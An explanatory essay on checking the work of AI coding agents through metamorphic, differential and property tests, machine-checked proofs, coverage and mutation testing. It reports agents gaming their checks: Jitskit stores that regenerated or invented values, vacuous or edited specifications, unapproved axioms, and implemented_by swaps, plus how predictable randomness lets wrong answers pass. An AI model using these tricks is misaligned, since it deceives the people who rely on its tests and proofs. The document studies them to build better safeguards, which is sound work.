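For some programs, checking a single answer is too hard for anyone to write a rule like `valid`. Metamorphic testing compares two answers instead. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks that the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) mentions the relation sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), which a tester can check without knowing the correct value of either sine.

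`merge_intervals` has several such relations, but not all of them detect the fault:

| Change to the input | What must happen to the covered points | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every endpoint | They move up by 5 | Always passes |
| Shuffle the list | Nothing | Always passes |
| Add an interval inside an existing one | Nothing | Fails when [2,3) joins [1,10) |
| Turn each [*a*,*b*) into [−*b*,−*a*) | They are mirrored around 0 | Fails on every nested pair |

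The third relation helps only a tester who has already thought of nested intervals. The mirror relation is more useful because it finds the fault even if the tester hasn't. For [1,10) and [2,3), the faulty function returns [1,3), whose mirror image is [−3,−1). For the mirrored input, it returns [−10,−2). These results differ, so at least one answer must be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, but in this case both are wrong.

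Naziri and colleagues give an example from programs that serve language models. A chatbot's reply has no single correct wording, but with suitable settings it should not depend on which other users' requests the server handles at the same time. The test sends the same request alongside different sets of other requests and compares the replies.

### Comparing with a reference program

In differential testing, the oracle is another program that does the same job. The reference can be slow, provided that it is simple enough to trust. This one works for whole-number endpoints:

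```python
def slow_merge(intervals):
    points = {x for start, end in intervals for x in range(start, end)}
    result = []
    for x in sorted(points):
        if result and result[-1][1] == x:
            result[-1] = (result[-1][0], x + 1)
        else:
            result.append((x, x + 1))
    return result
```

The reference program lists every covered number and joins neighbours. It never has to choose which of two ends to keep, so it cannot make the original mistake. However, it does join touching intervals. If the specification allows these to be either joined or left separate, the test must compare the points that the two results cover, because comparing the lists of intervals would reject correct code. A second version of the program is little use if it repeats the reasoning of the first, as most of the "differential" tests in Luu's experiment did.

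An Anthropic project of February 2026 used a much larger reference program. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler in Rust, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of independent tests to divide among themselves. They got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

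Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as the reference. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. The test was whether the resulting kernel worked, not whether the two compilers' output matched, because two correct compilers can translate the same program into different machine code. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler had not exposed a fault. If it broke, the script recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

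The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, can build a bootable Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. But it still relies on GCC for some steps. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a runnable program, are unfinished, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Starting Linux on x86 processors also requires a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. This reliance on GCC, which Carlini discloses, shows why a developer who wants an independent implementation should keep the reference program out of the submitted program's reach.

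*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that enforces this separation. Agents must rewrite Python libraries in JavaScript, or C and C++ libraries in Rust, without calling the originals. The original program supplies the expected outputs. Agents see four test cases for each task, and the rest are hidden. A task counts as solved only if every output matches exactly. With the agent tool OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, solving 51 percent of the JavaScript tasks and 45 percent of the Rust tasks.

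Exact matching works only if the program gives the same output every time. Zhang and colleagues ran each test case 20 times on the original program and discarded any whose output varied, for instance because it contained the time or a memory address. This prevents false failures but leaves unchecked any behaviour that appears only in the discarded cases.

When an agent has to speed up or translate an existing program, the original is a particularly good reference. Krentsel and colleagues point out that such a program already contains many decisions about unusual cases that nobody wrote down. But it may also contain bugs and behaviour that users no longer want. Comparing the two versions also covers only the inputs somebody tries, so if no test stores a 4-megabyte value, the comparison won't show whether the new version can.

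Even short, carefully chosen reference programs can be wrong. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of 164 small Python problems, comes with a standard solution to each. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 of these solutions failed a much larger set of tests. Five of those problems had ambiguous descriptions, but the other 16 solutions mishandled boundary values or unusual inputs, or were too slow. So when an agent's code disagrees with a reference program, somebody still has to investigate which one is right.

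### Checking each answer of an untrusted program

All these tests run before anyone uses the program, so the developer still has to assume that it will work as well on inputs the tests did not include. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan removed this assumption for some problems by treating the program as untrusted and checking each answer as it arrived.

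In their definition, a checker receives an input *x* and may run the program *P* on *x* and on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If *P*(*x*) is wrong, the checker rejects with high probability.

If *P*(*x*) is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept the output or report a bug. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to take much less time than solving the problem. This limits the extra computation and prevents the checker from being another solution with the same mistake.

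The function `valid` can be used in this way, although it is slower than `merge_intervals` and so does not meet the speed requirement. A room calendar could call `valid` on every result and use `slow_merge` whenever `valid` returns false. The faulty function would then not make a booked room appear free, even if no test had included a nested interval.

Rūsiņš Freivalds had published the best-known fast check in 1977. Suppose a program receives two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C* that it presents as their product. The ordinary way to multiply the matrices again takes about *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' test takes about 3*n*²:

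1. Choose a vector *r* of *n* numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Calculate *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and separately *Cr*.
3. Accept *C* if *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*, and otherwise reject it.

For example, let

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *AB* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and suppose that the program returns 51 where the product has 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test rejects the answer. It also does so with *r* = (1, 1). With (0, 0) or (1, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by 0 and the test accepts. A single check therefore misses this mistake half the time.

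No mistake has a better chance than that. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has some entry *d* that is not 0, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test accepts only if every entry of *Dr* is 0, and entry *i* has the form

*d* × *rⱼ* + (terms that do not involve *rⱼ*)

Whatever the other numbers in *r* are, changing *rⱼ* from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*. The sum can be 0 for at most one of the two values, so the test accepts a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. With 20 independent vectors, that probability is at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million. If the arithmetic is exact, a correct product always passes.

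Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while 20 checks take about 60 million. The bound holds for every input and every wrong answer, no matter how often the program fails or whether the mistake was deliberate.

The check depends on choosing *r* after the program has returned *C*. If the program has access to *r* = (1, 1) beforehand, it can return [[20, 21], [43, 50]], and the test accepts because the two errors in the first row cancel. Using 20 vectors doesn't prevent this for large matrices if the program has all of them in advance. Each row of *D* then has to satisfy 20 equations but has 1,000 unknowns, so there are always wrong answers that pass every check.

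### The key-value store and its predictable values

The database that gained a sixfold speed-up by no longer storing its users' values had a similar weakness in its tests. The tests correctly required a request for a key to return the last value saved under that key, but the program could work out the values without storing them.

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents Jitskit, a system in which agents write a complete key-value store for a particular workload and keep revising it to make it faster. One run made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then the store suddenly became much faster. A reviewer, surprised by the jump, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers requests. The benchmark had generated each value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only 16 bytes for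 each key and recalculated the rest on demand, and every byte it returned was correct.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in other forms. One program stored only a single bit for each key, to record that the key existed, and made up a value whenever one was requested. It appeared to be 37 times faster. Stores normally use a hash function to spread keys over the available memory, but the keys in this test were consecutive whole numbers, so in another program the agent used each number directly as a position. This raised the speed by 17 percent, but with most real keys, different entries would have been assigned the same position.

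As with Freivalds' test, the remedy is randomness that the program cannot predict. Liu and colleagues put a new random tag in the values for every run, so a store had to keep the values to return them. They also randomly rearranged the keys in a way the agent could not see. They recommend that, if a customer's keys really are consecutive numbers, this fact be added to the specification, which makes the shortcut a legitimate optimisation.

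Some of the gains remained after these changes. Jitskit's final programs passed all their correctness tests and were faster than the best existing store on each of the 18 workloads, by up to 4.6 times. Even so, some serious faults were very hard to catch. In one version, a read during an update could return a mixture of old and new bytes. This affected 3 of 675 million reads, and ten code reviews had missed it. Another design silently discarded a write if it had to search more than 64 places for a free slot. The code included a comment that this was "extremely rare". Liu and colleagues doubt that more testing is enough for such cases, because skipping a slow step that the tests seldom reach will always improve the measured speed.

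### What studies of property tests have found

Most studies have tested established software. Maaz and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, tested them with Hypothesis and examined each failure before reporting it. It found that NumPy's generator for a distribution of non-negative numbers sometimes returned negative ones. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, a function that should have split a dictionary into pieces returned the first piece repeatedly, so the dictionary could not be reassembled.

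The agent produced 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 that had passed a first screening and judged 56 percent to be valid bugs. The cost was about $10 per valid bug. Judging validity was difficult, and the two reviewers' initial ratings agreed only modestly.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including two databases and two compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's recent reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected 3, and had not yet answered the rest. One of the bugs was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The agent wrote a 92-line implementation of the manual's rules and compared it with cronie. For a job set to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday as a run time.

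Raw failures are much less reliable than these filed reports. Naziri and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 different failures from the agent's tests and found that only 9 were real faults. In most of the others, the test required behavior that the program had never guaranteed. A coding agent that treats every raw failure as a bug will damage correct code.

The best evidence on code written by models comes from *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). There, one model writes a program, and a second writes properties based on the problem's description and discards any that contradict the public examples. If the program violates a property, the first model receives the shortest failing input and tries again, up to five times.

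On competition problems from LiveCodeBench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 63.1 to 75.5 percent. Most of that gain probably comes from allowing five attempts, because the best competing method also allowed five and reached 72.8 percent. In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of the properties, He and colleagues gave the model a single chance to repair programs that had failed a test. On hard problems, 28.1 percent of the programs were correct at the start. The figure rose to 32.0 percent when the model received the expected and actual outputs, and to 36.2 percent when it received the same failure described as a broken rule.

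Checking an answer also seems easier for a model than producing one. On 100 problems, a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct programs 63 percent of the time, while its checks were accurate 87 percent of the time. On the hardest third, it wrote correct programs 32 percent of the time, and its checks were accurate 76 percent of the time. This helps explain why properties can catch mistakes even when the same model writes both the program and the properties.

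Property checks still miss many mistakes. In one experiment by He and colleagues, 25.3 percent of the programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. After the researchers added the property checks, 12.6 percent still did, so the checks missed about half of the wrong programs.

Tanaka and colleagues compared properties with ordinary examples on the 16 faulty solutions from HumanEval. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test, and the researchers removed the incorrect ones. Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 faults, including two that the other missed, so together they exposed 13. The sample is tiny, but a plausible explanation is that random inputs are good at finding problems nobody expected, while examples let a tester try a particular value they suspect.

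### Weak properties and unsuitable generators

A property that is true of every correct answer may be true of many wrong ones too. Naziri and colleagues use sorting as an example: a function that loses half of a list still passes a test that checks only whether the output is in order. An empty list is always in order. The rule for `merge_intervals` really has three parts, and each of them stops a different wrong function:

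| Wrong function | Sorted, without overlaps | Covers every input point | Covers nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Returns one interval from the smallest start to the largest end | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Returns the input unchanged | Fails | Passes | Passes |

A function that always returns an empty list also satisfies all four metamorphic relations. Before relying on a set of properties, a developer should try them on a few trivial programs like these. *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 100 problems in which agents write property tests from a library's documentation, does something similar with realistic bugs. It runs each test on a library with a planted bug, then again after removing the bug.

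An agent that reads faulty code may infer a property that allows the fault, just as it may copy a wrong expected value. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) therefore derives the properties from the specification. But a sensible reading of the documentation can also be wrong. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested whether a Python function for the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. The function sometimes returned other days, and the maintainers explained that this was intended, because it can give dates in the old Julian calendar.

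Even a correct property can miss a fault if the generator rarely produces inputs that trigger it. Suppose the generator chooses each interval's start from a million whole numbers and its length from 1 to 10. Two such intervals almost never overlap, so this wider range is worse at finding the fault than endpoints from 0 to 99. The chance that one interval is nested strictly inside the other is about 2.4 in a million, so even a test of 10,000 pairs would miss the fault about 98 percent of the time. Small ranges make overlaps common, and a developer can combine them with large ranges to cover big numbers too.

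An agent that knows the generator's limits can exploit them. If the generator only draws endpoints below 100, a function that gives wrong results only for endpoints of 100 or more will pass every time, even if the developer keeps the random seed secret. The bound of *k* × 0.99^*n* doesn't cover these errors, because it applies only to mistakes on inputs that the generator can draw.

Generators for more complicated inputs often leave out cases by design. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that sends random queries to the PostgreSQL database and ignores any the database rejects, because some may be invalid. The test therefore cannot detect when PostgreSQL rejects a valid query. Other behaviour is hard to observe from outside. For example, cronie does not show how it has interpreted a line of its settings, so a test may have to exceed one of cronie's limits to find out.

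Nobody has a rule for deciding some qualities, such as whether the calendar's error messages are clear, whether its code will be easy to change next year, or whether a summary of the week's bookings mentions the important ones. Krentsel and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state the rule behind their judgement. A developer can collect such judgements and compare new results with them, but this means going back to a list of stored answers, which the agent must not see.

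## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

Random tests of `merge_intervals` can only sample its inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them because it is a single argument about an arbitrary list.

In formal verification, someone states the specification in logic, the agent supplies the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a checking program accepts or rejects the proof. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the specification as a pair (*P*, *Q*), where the precondition *P* describes the allowed inputs and the postcondition *Q* describes how the output must relate to the input. The proof must show that for every input satisfying *P*, the program finishes and its output satisfies *Q*.

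Most of the research on coding agents uses one of three languages:

- Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which the agent writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.
- Dafny is a language in which programmers attach conditions to their code, and an automated solver tries to prove them.
- Verus brings Dafny's approach to programs in Rust.

### How a proof covers every input

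To prove a loop correct, the agent looks for an invariant, a condition that holds before the first iteration and that every iteration preserves. The condition then holds at the end, however many iterations there are. A suitable invariant for `merge_intervals` is that `merged` covers exactly the points in the intervals handled so far. This is true at the start, when no intervals have been handled.

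Suppose the last interval in `merged` is [*s*,*e*) and the next one is [*a*,*b*), with *s* ≤ *a* ≤ *e*. Together they cover everything from *s* up to the larger of *e* and *b*. The faulty function replaces [*s*,*e*) with [*s*,*b*), which covers the same points only if *e* ≤ *b*. Nothing guarantees that, so the proof fails at this step, for exactly the nested case that `test_overlap` missed. If the function uses the larger of *e* and *b*, the step holds for all values.

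### A specification that an empty list satisfies

The whole specification of `merge_intervals` fits in a few lines:

```
For every list L of intervals in which each start is below its end,
the result R = merge_intervals(L) satisfies:

(1) every [a, b) in R has a < b, and
    if [a, b) comes before [c, d) in R, then b ≤ c

(2) for every number x:
    x lies in some interval of L if and only if
    x lies in some interval of R

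Here "x lies in [a, b)" means a ≤ x and x < b.
```

Condition (1) requires the result to be sorted and free of overlaps. If the specification includes only this condition, the function that always returns an empty list meets it, just as it passed the property check for order. The agent could prove this in a line or two, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. The original faulty function also meets condition (1), because it loses points but never returns overlapping intervals.

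Condition (2) excludes both functions, because each of them loses points that the input covers.

### Gaming the statement instead of the tests

An agent that cannot get the checker to accept an invalid proof can still try to prove something easier. If it may edit the specification, it can delete condition (2), or add a precondition that no input satisfies, which makes the specification hold for any program. Somebody other than the agent therefore has to write the specification, and the grader has to restore the official version before it checks the proof.

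Training can push a model towards such empty statements. *SpecRL* (2026) describes rewarding a model for writing specifications that a verifier accepts. A specification such as `ensures true`, which every output satisfies, can earn a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails verification, so the method gives empty specifications no reward. Other weak statements are harder to recognise automatically. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a program about intervals, where a model may assert `len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of every list.

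Agents can still take shortcuts when the specification is fixed. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents build distributed key-value stores, which keep copies of data on several machines, and prove them correct in Rocq, another proof assistant. Without a final audit, only 7 of 21 runs produced a genuine proof. Nine left gaps or added unproved assumptions, and five produced vacuous proofs, much as some of Luu's agents had. When a fixed script audited each finished proof and sent failures back to the agents, 20 of 21 runs ended with a genuine proof.

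*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of Lean projects with safeguards similar to those of a protected test run. The grader copies only the parts that the agent may write into a fresh version of the project and rejects proofs that depend on unapproved assumptions. A further screen checks for tricks that make proofs trivial. In runs by the strongest agent, the grader had rejected the attempt as cheating for about 14 percent of the specifications that remained unproved.

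### The argument for proofs in benchmarks

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (2026), Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should include tasks that require a proof. They would still keep tests, and they accept that much software cannot be fully verified today.

The first argument for machine-checked proofs is that even better tests leave some inputs untried. Java's standard binary search, for example, contained a fault for nearly a decade. To find the middle of a range, it added two positions, and in a very large array the sum could exceed the integer type's maximum. Every test array had been too small to trigger the fault.

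They also appeal to Rice's theorem, published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as always returning the right intervals, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A proof about `merge_intervals` is still possible, because the agent needs an argument for only one program and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows. The agent may fail to find an argument, however, so a correct program can remain unproved. Rice's theorem limits fully automatic verifiers as much as it limits tests, so the main argument against tests is that they leave some inputs untried.

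The second argument comes from an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Each model wrote Lean functions for 189 tasks from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of code, specifications and proofs, and for 153 tasks from a similar benchmark, VeriBench. If a function passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

| Outcome | VERINA, Opus 4.6 | VERINA, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
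|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed the tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Did not reach the tests | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |

The experiment did not confirm any false passes. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproved functions are probably correct, and say they were measuring how often a model can justify its code. That rate depends heavily on the method. The more elaborate system built by Agarwal and colleagues produced code and proofs for 176 of the 189 VERINA tasks.

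For the third argument, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in the mathematics library SymPy, in a function that lists the derangements of a sequence (rearrangements in which no item keeps its place). The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself, so for [1,0] it accepted [1,0], in which nothing has moved. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the input at each position, and Lean verified that the repaired code meets it and the old code does not.

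These specifications had a median length of only 28 lines, but the researchers already knew about the bugs. A test on [1,0] would also have caught this bug. The researchers chose the six from about twenty attempts. The SymPy specification is deliberately incomplete, so a function that rejects every candidate would satisfy it.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that benchmark tests miss faults. It includes formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0 percent of the issues. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then searched for a new test that the official fix passed and the agent's patch failed. Rejecting the patches that failed such a test lowered the pass rate to 58.2 percent. Some of the differences may involve behaviour that the issue left open. The auditor found them by running more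 tests, without any proofs, so the result shows that the original tests were weak but not that a proof was needed to reveal this.

### The work of writing a specification

A specification may be as hard to write as the program. The one for `merge_intervals` is about as long as the function, although its author does not have to decide how to combine two intervals and so cannot make the mistake of keeping the wrong end. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that people write a benchmark's specification once and then use it to judge every model. This is reasonable for benchmarks, but a team that needs only one program has to do all the work of writing a specification just for that program.

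When Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification, it passed the hidden tests on 94.0 to 96.2 percent of the issues, depending on the verification tool. Telling the agent only which functions and files to change raised the rate to 88.2 percent, so most of the gain came from the specification's content. When the agent had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, the rate was 83.8 to 85.6 percent, no better than with no specification.

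In a separate experiment, the model wrote specifications, and a panel of AI auditors approved only 56 percent of them. The most common fault, in 42.5 percent of them, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the issue required. The system that produced the researchers' own specifications could see the official fix and the tests, which a developer with a new task would not have.

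Human experts also make mistakes in logic. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks with human-written Lean specifications. They found faults in 80 of these, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. A frequent mistake was writing "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P*, then *Q*". In the specification of `merge_intervals`, this would require every input interval to have its start below its end. A function cannot guarantee that about its input, so even correct code would fail.

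A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because incorrect code can still satisfy it. Claude produced code with a valid proof for 34 of the tasks that had a flawed specification or definition.

The CLEVER audit also found 13 tasks whose descriptions allowed more than one sensible reading. The description of `merge_intervals` is similarly ambiguous about touching intervals. Condition (1) lets the function return [1,2) and [2,3) separately. Changing `b ≤ c` to `b < c` would require it to join them, and a proof cannot show which version the user wants.

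### Weak specifications written by models

A high verification rate means little unless readers know what was proved. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a Dafny program before translating it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of 1,640 programs for HumanEval problems, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs would finish, but not that they would return the right answer. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the figure does not measure how well the model could write one if asked.

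Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every component to have a postcondition referring to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11 percent) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (15 percent) on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could have contributed.

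Models are better at writing specifications from existing code than from requirements. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was given only the code of C programs, and a verifier confirmed that the code met 36.6 percent of the model's specifications. For one group of programs with complicated control flow, models given the requirements and the function's interface succeeded in only 5 of 663 attempts. But a specification derived from faulty code may describe the fault, as a test does when its expected value is copied from the code's output, and the verifier will then confirm that the faulty code meets the specification.

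One way to check that a formal specification matches the request is to translate it back into English. In *claimcheck*, by Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), one model does this without seeing the request, so the request cannot influence the translation. A second model then compares the two English texts. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the translation showed that the specification called for removing the last.

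On 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages, the method judged 88 to 93 percent correctly, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements, compared with 80 to 84 percent for a single model that saw both texts. When the second model could also see the formal statement, the advantage over a well-instructed single model nearly disappeared for the strongest judge. A developer can check the same translation without a second model. For condition (1) alone, the translation would be "the result is in order and has no overlaps", and a person who wanted a room calendar could notice that it doesn't mention the bookings.

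### Speed, appearance and outside services

A proof guarantees only what the specification includes. The `slow_merge` function, which lists every covered number, satisfies both conditions for whole-number endpoints but would be useless for an interval from 0 to a trillion. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes met VERINA's specifications with exponential-time programs, so the researchers added a written instruction about the algorithm to each task. In *Vero*, agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one in five cases. They proved all 250 specifications in those cases, but only 201 when they had to use the original algorithm.

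A developer can specify a limit on the number of steps the program takes, but that makes the proof harder. Like a property, a formal specification cannot capture how the calendar looks. If the calendar sends bookings to an outside service, the developer can state how that service should respond and prove the rest, but the proof will not hold if the service behaves differently.

Some ordinary maintenance also leaves nothing to prove. Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and it failed on 22 of them with every verification tool. Most of those 22 tasks only involved renaming or moving code.

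### What agents can prove so far

The 2025 paper *A benchmark for vericoding* reports baseline success rates for writing verified code from a formal specification. On 157 tasks taken from VERINA, GPT-5's success rate varied widely by language, from 76 percent in Dafny to 31 percent in Verus.

Success rates rose quickly in 2026. The later figures below for VERINA and AlgoVeri (a set of classical algorithms) come from Agarwal and colleagues, and the later figure for CLEVER comes from Sosso and colleagues. For DafnyBench, *AutoSpec* (2026) reports the earlier result, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports the later one. *AutoSpec* also adds a new Lean benchmark.

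| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Supply missing proof hints for 782 programs | 68% | 93% |
| VERINA | Write code and proofs for 189 tasks | 20% | 93% |
| AlgoVeri | Write code and proofs for 77 algorithms | 40% | 84% |
| CLEVER | Write specifications, code and proofs for 161 tasks | 0.6% | 37% |
| AutoSpec | Complete 159 verification tasks in Lean | | 73% |
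| Vero | Write code and proofs for 43 multi-file projects | | 63% |
| Lean4Commit0 | Write code and proofs for core functions of 108 libraries | | 22% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models, budgets and numbers of attempts differ. Faulty specifications also lower some scores. GPT-5.4 wrote code and proved it correct for 72 (92 percent) of the 78 CLEVER tasks without a known flaw. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models proved that 12 of VERINA's specifications were impossible to satisfy.

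Larger projects remain much harder than single functions. On *Vero*, GPT-5.5 at very high effort proved 87 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, with a limit of 90 minutes per project. The projects it completed usually had intermediate results that many proofs could use. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, solved 73 percent of the AutoSpec tasks overall but less than half of those in the second of AutoSpec's two tiers.

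Distributed key-value stores are a promising use for machine-checked proofs, because messages can arrive in too many orders to test them all. Given seven specifications of how such stores should handle reads and writes, Codex and Claude Code each succeeded with two. Agarwal and colleagues' system completed all seven, at an average of 6.9 hours and $106 each. An earlier proof for such a store took experts 9 to 12 months. Here, an expert needed a few days to write six of the specifications, so most of the remaining human work is stating what to prove.

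### What still has to be trusted

A fault in the checker could let it accept a false proof. Lean's developers keep its kernel small for this reason. Amrollahi and colleagues describe such faults as rare. Dafny also depends on its automated solver, a much larger program.

A proof may rest on unproved assumptions. In Lean, `sorry` marks a gap in a proof, and an `axiom` is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If an agent adds an axiom that `merge_intervals` always covers the right points, it has assumed most of what it was supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a grader can compare them with an approved list.

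Some axioms are hard to avoid because a repair in a large project calls many existing functions, and proving all of them correct would take too long. Ma and colleagues therefore used axioms to describe the functions that a repair left unchanged, and ran those functions on random and hand-picked inputs to look for violations of the axioms.

The compiler, which turns the proved program into executable code, can also introduce faults. Lean's `implemented_by` instruction makes the compiler use different code from the code that was proved. This can make programs faster, but an agent could use it to prove one function and run another, so the grader for *Vero* screens for suspicious uses.

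Finally, the proved program has to match the one that people use. If the calendar runs in Python and the proof is about a Lean version of `merge_intervals`, someone has to show that the two behave alike. The Lean version may also simplify how the real program behaves. A proof that treats array positions as whole numbers of unlimited size would have missed the bug in Java's binary search. *SWE-Proof* compared a runnable version of each proved program with the real Python function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. For two of the three verification tools, an agent first had to translate the proved program into Python, and the paper calls that translation the weakest link in its guarantee.

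## Measuring whether the tests are good enough

Most software will never have a proof of correctness, so its developers depend on tests. Even tests that the agent has neither written nor read may be too weak to catch wrong code, or may fail correct code by checking for something the specification doesn't require. Developers can measure both problems by running the tests on programs they already know to be right or wrong.

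### What coverage leaves out

The usual measure of a test suite is code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) uses two common forms. Line coverage counts the lines that the tests run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that the tests reach, such as an `if` condition being true or false.

`test_overlap` scores 100 percent on both for the faulty `merge_intervals`. The first interval takes the `else` branch because `merged` is still empty, and the second takes the `if` branch, so every line runs. Deleting the assertion would not change the score, because coverage records only which lines ran. *SWE-ABS* (2026) explains that a faulty program can follow the same path as a correct one and produce a wrong result that no assertion checks.

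*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) reviews earlier research on measuring test quality. In one example, tests of a parser executed 83 percent of its statements but checked none of the parsed results. Another study generated 31,000 test suites for five programs and, after controlling for suite size, found only a low to moderate correlation between a suite's coverage and its ability to detect faults.

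Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a suite provides no evidence about a line it never runs. Agents often do not measure coverage. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests for existing projects, and found no attempt to measure coverage in 56 percent of them. In 15 percent, the agent left relevant code unread or knowingly omitted behaviour it should have tested.

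A developer can find tests without useful assertions by replacing a function's body with a stub that does nothing and checking which tests still pass. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a case where the stub for a mail-processing function returned 0. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on already-seen messages, asserting that the result was 0, that no calls had occurred and that two messages remained. All three assertions also held for the stub.

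Pasternak and colleagues found that the share of agents' tests that passed on stubs was lowest in Python, higher in C++ and highest in Rust. Differences between the stubs may explain part of this. The Python stubs returned `None`, which few tests expect, while some in C++ and Rust returned an empty or default value, which is occasionally the right answer. For example, a stub of `merge_intervals` that returns an empty list passes a valid test of an empty input. A developer should therefore read tests that pass on stubs before deleting them.

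### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many mutants, each a copy of the program with one small change, and runs the suite on each. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant survives if no test kills it.

Suppose somebody has repaired `merge_intervals` so that it keeps the larger end:

```python
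merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
```

Here are five possible mutants of the repaired function:

| Change | `test_overlap` | Test with [1,10) and [2,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the later interval's end instead of the larger end | Survives | Killed |
| Keep the smaller end | Killed | Killed |
| Do not sort the input | Survives | Survives |
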